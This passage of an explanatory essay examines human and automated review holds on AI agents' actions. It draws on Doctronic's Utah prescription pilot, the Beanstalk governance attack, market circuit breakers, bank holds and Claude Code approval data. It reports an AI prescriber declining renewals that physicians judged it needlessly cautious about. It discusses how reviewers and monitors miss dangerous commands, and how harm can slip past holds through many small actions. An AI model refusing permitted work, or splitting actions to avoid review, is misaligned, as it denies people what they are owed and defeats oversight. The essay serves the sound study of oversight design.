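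An older Utah pilot shows that even complete review can be hard to interpret. In the pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of them thought the renewal was appropriate, so the second physician agreed with the system in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. According to slides from the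 State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

A 9% disagreement rate therefore doesn't mean that the system was wrong 9% of the time. A physician who sees the recommendation first may be inclined to accept it even if it is wrong. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

The system declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions, and physicians thought it was too cautious in nearly a third of those cases. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called in April 2026 for its immediate suspension. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still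 in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal.

### Timelocks on blockchains

Financial systems used automatic waits long before today's AI agents existed. One newer kind is the timelock, which is used in programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. These programs can hold and move money without a bank, and the people who own a program's tokens often vote on changes to it. A timelock delays an approved change, usually by a day or more, so that users can read it and withdraw their money, or somebody can have it cancelled.

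Timelocks have both helped and hurt the lending service Compound. In July 2024 its token holders narrowly voted to give about $24 million to a project run by a group of large holders. The group agreed to withdraw the plan during the timelock, after other holders objected. But in September 2021 a faulty update began giving away tokens, and any repair had to go through about a week of voting and waiting while roughly $80 million in tokens was at risk.

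The 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a service that issued its own dollar-linked currency, shows that a wait at the wrong point in the process may do nothing. Beanstalk normally put a proposal into force only after voting had closed, but under an emergency procedure, a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect once it was a day old.

gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis* that the attacker submitted one proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine, then waited a day. The attacker then took out more than $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower has to repay within the same transaction. This gave the attacker 79% of the votes, according to the security firm Halborn. In that same transaction, the attacker passed both proposals, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft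 at about $77 million in users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own currency.

The one-day delay came before the decisive vote instead of after it, so nobody had time to react once the attacker had the votes, and the attacker needed to own them for only an instant. The malicious proposal had been public for a day, but no one stopped it. The developers could shut off voting and pause the service, and they did so after the theft. They could have done so the day before if someone had understood the proposal and warned them.

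The ordinary procedure would have blocked this attack, because a borrower couldn't have voted and executed the proposal in one transaction. The attacker avoided it by using the emergency exception. Beanstalk later replaced token voting with a wallet that several community members control jointly.

### Circuit breakers and payment holds

Stock-exchange circuit breakers stop trading after a sharp fall in prices, so that investors can check the news, find cash and place new orders. US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020 the 7% halt took effect on four days, and on three of them the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This doesn't show that the halts failed, because prices might have fallen further without them, and the market never reached the 13% limit.

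China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities abandoned the system that night. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had a strong reason to sell before the market closed, much as landowners cut their pines before woodpeckers could arrive. Advance notice of a hold could give an AI agent, or the person directing it, the same reason to hurry.

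A bank hold applies to a single payment, so it is closer to a hold on an agent's action. British banks usually have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024 they have been allowed up to three more business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. They are supposed to use the time to contact the customer or the police.

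It's hard to tell how much fraud this has prevented. In the same month, Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, which gave banks another reason to stop suspicious payments. A customer may also confirm a payment to a criminal when the bank calls, because fraudsters often tell their victims to expect the call and to insist that the payment is genuine. A family member or a police officer may be a better reviewer in that case, because the fraudster hasn't spoken to them.

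### A longer hold doesn't add reviewers

Suppose a company holds 10,000 of its AI agents' actions for review each day. Twenty reviewers work eight hours each and spend five minutes on each action. Each reviewer gets through 12 actions an hour, so the team reviews 20 × 8 × 12 = 1,920 a day, or about 19%.

Extending the hold from 24 to 72 hours doesn't change that share. If every action stays for its full hold, the queue grows from 10,000 to 30,000, but 10,000 new actions still arrive each day and the team still examines 1,920. The rest reach the end of their hold unexamined, two days later than before.

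| Arrangement | Held each day | Examined each day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, five minutes each, 24-hour hold | 10,000 | 1,920 | 19% |
| The same with a 72-hour hold | 10,000 | 1,920 | 19% |
| 105 reviewers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 20 reviewers, 57 seconds each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 20 reviewers, only one action in ten held | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

Reviewers will probably miss much more if they save time by spending less than a minute on each action. Holding fewer actions is a better way to reduce their work, if the company can tell which actions matter.

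A longer hold does help when the work comes in bursts. If agents propose 4,000 actions on Monday and 1,000 on every other day, the daily average is about 1,430, which the team can handle. With a 24-hour hold, the hold on more than 2,000 of Monday's actions would expire before anyone examined them. With a 72-hour hold, the reviewers could finish them on Tuesday and Wednesday. A longer hold also helps when a reviewer has to wait for an answer from someone else, such as a supplier confirming a new bank account.

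When reviewers can examine only about a fifth of the actions, it matters a great deal whether the rest go ahead or lapse by default. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are bad, and the reviewers choose at random which to examine and refuse 80% of the bad ones they see. They will see about 19 bad actions and stop 15. If unexamined actions go ahead, the other 85 bad actions will take effect. If unexamined actions lapse, only about four bad actions will take effect, but roughly 8,000 good ones will also lapse.

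### Five premises behind a hold

The case for holding an agent's actions rests on five premises:

1. The harm comes only when the action takes effect.
2. The reviewer can recognize a bad action.
3. The reviewer will refuse it.
4. Waiting is safe.
5. The agent can't do the same harm through many small actions that nobody holds.

A payment or deletion usually has no effect while it waits for review, but some actions can do harm before a reviewer approves them. If an agent asks to sell a large block of shares and other traders find out during the hold, the price may fall before the sale. An agent that copies medical records into a draft email has already exposed them to whoever reviews the draft. A company has to prevent that kind of exposure by limiting which files the agent can open.

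Some kinds of bad action are much easier for a reviewer to recognize than others. A clerk can compare a bank account number with an invoice without understanding the company's finances, but two thousand lines of new code are much harder to judge in five minutes. Even trained people disagree about the same prescription, as Doctronic's physicians did, so some actions will have no clearly correct verdict.

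Waiting isn't safe for a patient who is about to run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that failing to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that around 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. Pavelle has an interest in a large figure, but a prescription that lapses because no physician reviewed the renewal could clearly hurt someone. An agent also can't wait a day to disconnect an infected computer from a network. For actions like these, the company should either have reviewers on call or let the agent act and review the action afterward.

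An action can also become wrong during the hold. If an agent asks on Monday to buy a machine part, the price may no longer be good by Thursday, and the company may have already bought the part from someone else. Software should therefore check the relevant facts again before it carries out an approved action.

A hold that applies only to actions above a certain size misses harm that builds up from smaller ones. Suppose a company holds payments over $1,000, and a faulty agent makes 400 payments of $500 in a day. The company loses $200,000 without a reviewer seeing any of the payments. An ordinary billing error could cause this, even if the agent isn't trying to avoid review. A limit on the running total would catch it. If payments needed review once the agent had spent $20,000 in a day, the hold would begin after the fortieth payment. Totals work well for money, but it's less obvious how to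 add up the harm from a thousand slightly misleading emails.

### Why reviewers approve almost everything

The premise that reviewers will refuse bad actions has the clearest evidence against it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests.

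Most commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. A better test includes commands that people ought to refuse. In such a test by Anthropic, reported by the developer site Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline suggests fatigue, but even fresh reviewers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands. Many probably couldn't tell what a command would do, or trusted the agent not to propose anything harmful. Rest breaks and shorter sessions would reduce fatigue but would hardly help with these problems.

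In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, a wait was worthwhile only if the reviewer stopped at least 20% of bad actions. By that standard, a hold reviewed by the people in Anthropic's test would have been a net loss, even at the start of a session.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with about 3% of its individual requests. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they'd like a different approach rather than because it is dangerous. But they support asking for fewer and more meaningful approvals, as Magentic-UI does with its plans.

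A company can measure its reviewers' attention by adding harmless test actions that they should refuse. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers miss most of the tests, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. Nolla's and Doctronic's physicians could take the same test, with invented patients who should not get the drug.

### When the agent knows more than its reviewer

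As agents become more capable, bad actions get harder for reviewers to recognize. A reviewer who understands less than the agent will approve some harmful actions that look sensible and refuse some good ones that look strange. The reviewer may also fail to see how several small actions fit together. Reviewers also become less willing to refuse, because someone who usually turns out to be wrong has good reason to defer to the agent. The dangers of waiting depend less on this difference in understanding, since a patient who needs medicine today needs it whether or not the agent understands the case better than the reviewer.

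Suppose an agent makes one bad proposal in every 1,000, and the reviewer objects to 80% of bad proposals and, by mistake, to 5% of good ones. Per 1,000 proposals, the reviewer will raise about 50 mistaken objections and 0.8 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of the objections are right. Refusing every proposal the reviewer objects to is still worthwhile if the harm from a bad action is more than about 60 times the benefit of a good one. A ratio that high seems plausible for an agent that could delete a hospital's records, but not for one that books meeting rooms.

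The gap matters less if checking an action is easier than thinking of it. A reviewer who can't find the cheapest way to ship a thousand parcels can still confirm that a proposed route reaches every address. Companies could require agents to submit each action with something people can check, such as a test result or a list of everything that would change. This evidence should come from a separate system where possible, since a reviewer who relies on the agent's own explanation is likely to share its mistakes.

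AI reviewers can help with volume and fatigue. In the test that Hyrax describes, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse late in a session. Anthropic reports that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and in August 2026 the company made automated review the default for most individual users and small teams. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it run for longer, so independent testers should repeat the comparison, although the difference between 89% and 13.6% is very large.

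Having a person review the commands that an AI classifier flags doesn't necessarily improve the result. If the classifier flags 89 of 100 dangerous commands and the person making the final decision refuses only 13.6% of those, that person stops 12, whereas the classifier alone would have blocked 89. A warning would surely make most people more careful than that, but a company should either find out how much more careful before it lets people overrule the classifier, or require a second person to approve each flagged action.

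Two AI reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 11% of bad actions independently, about 1.2% will get past both. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss the same 11%. Models from the same company, trained in similar ways, are likely to be somewhere in between. They may also share blind spots with the agent they review. The best evidence of an AI reviewer's independence would be its record on mistakes the agent itself failed to notice.

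### Correcting mistakes afterward

Many people who work with agents would rather step in when something goes wrong than approve each action in advance. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, according to the news site The Decoder, which describes a study by Anthropic. Among experienced users this share rises to over 40%, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports. Experienced users apparently watch the agent's work and step in when they see a problem. They may also interrupt more because they give it harder tasks.

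Reviewing actions afterward avoids delaying good ones and lets the reviewer see what happened instead of predicting it. The people affected can also point out mistakes. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and the company refers those who aren't getting the results they want to a clinician, so physicians spend their time on cases where something seems wrong. Anthropic also reports a gain in output. Among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automated review, its users delivered about 25% more completed code changes. However, those users chose to turn it on and may have been more productive anyway.

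Whether it is better to review actions before or after they take effect depends on how much of the damage people can undo. In the earlier example, a reviewer who stops 60% of bad actions beforehand prevents an average loss of 6, but waiting causes a loss of 2, so the net gain is 4. If the reviewer instead finds the same 60% afterward and can undo a share *u* of the damage, the gain is 6*u*, with no loss from waiting. Reviewing afterward is then better if *u* is more than two-thirds. If visible consequences help the reviewer find 80% of the bad actions, the gain rises to 8*u*, and reviewing afterward is better if *u* is more than half.

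On this reasoning, most software changes should go ahead and most large payments to strangers should wait. A programmer can restore the previous version of a file in seconds, but a bank may never recover money that a criminal has moved abroad.

Later review also fails if nobody notices the harm. Suppose Nolla's system eventually treated 1,000 patients a week and made a serious mistake with two of them. A physician who checked 50 prescriptions at random would have only about a 10% chance each week of seeing either mistake. If the patients complained, the company would find out much sooner. But if the mistake was prescribing a cream that slowly did harm without obvious symptoms, the weekly sample might be the only way to discover it. That would take about ten weeks on average, and about 20 patients would have been given the cream by then. A physician could find such mistakes sooner by concentrating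 on unusual cases, and the state could require the company to go back to advance approval as soon as the sample turned up a serious error.
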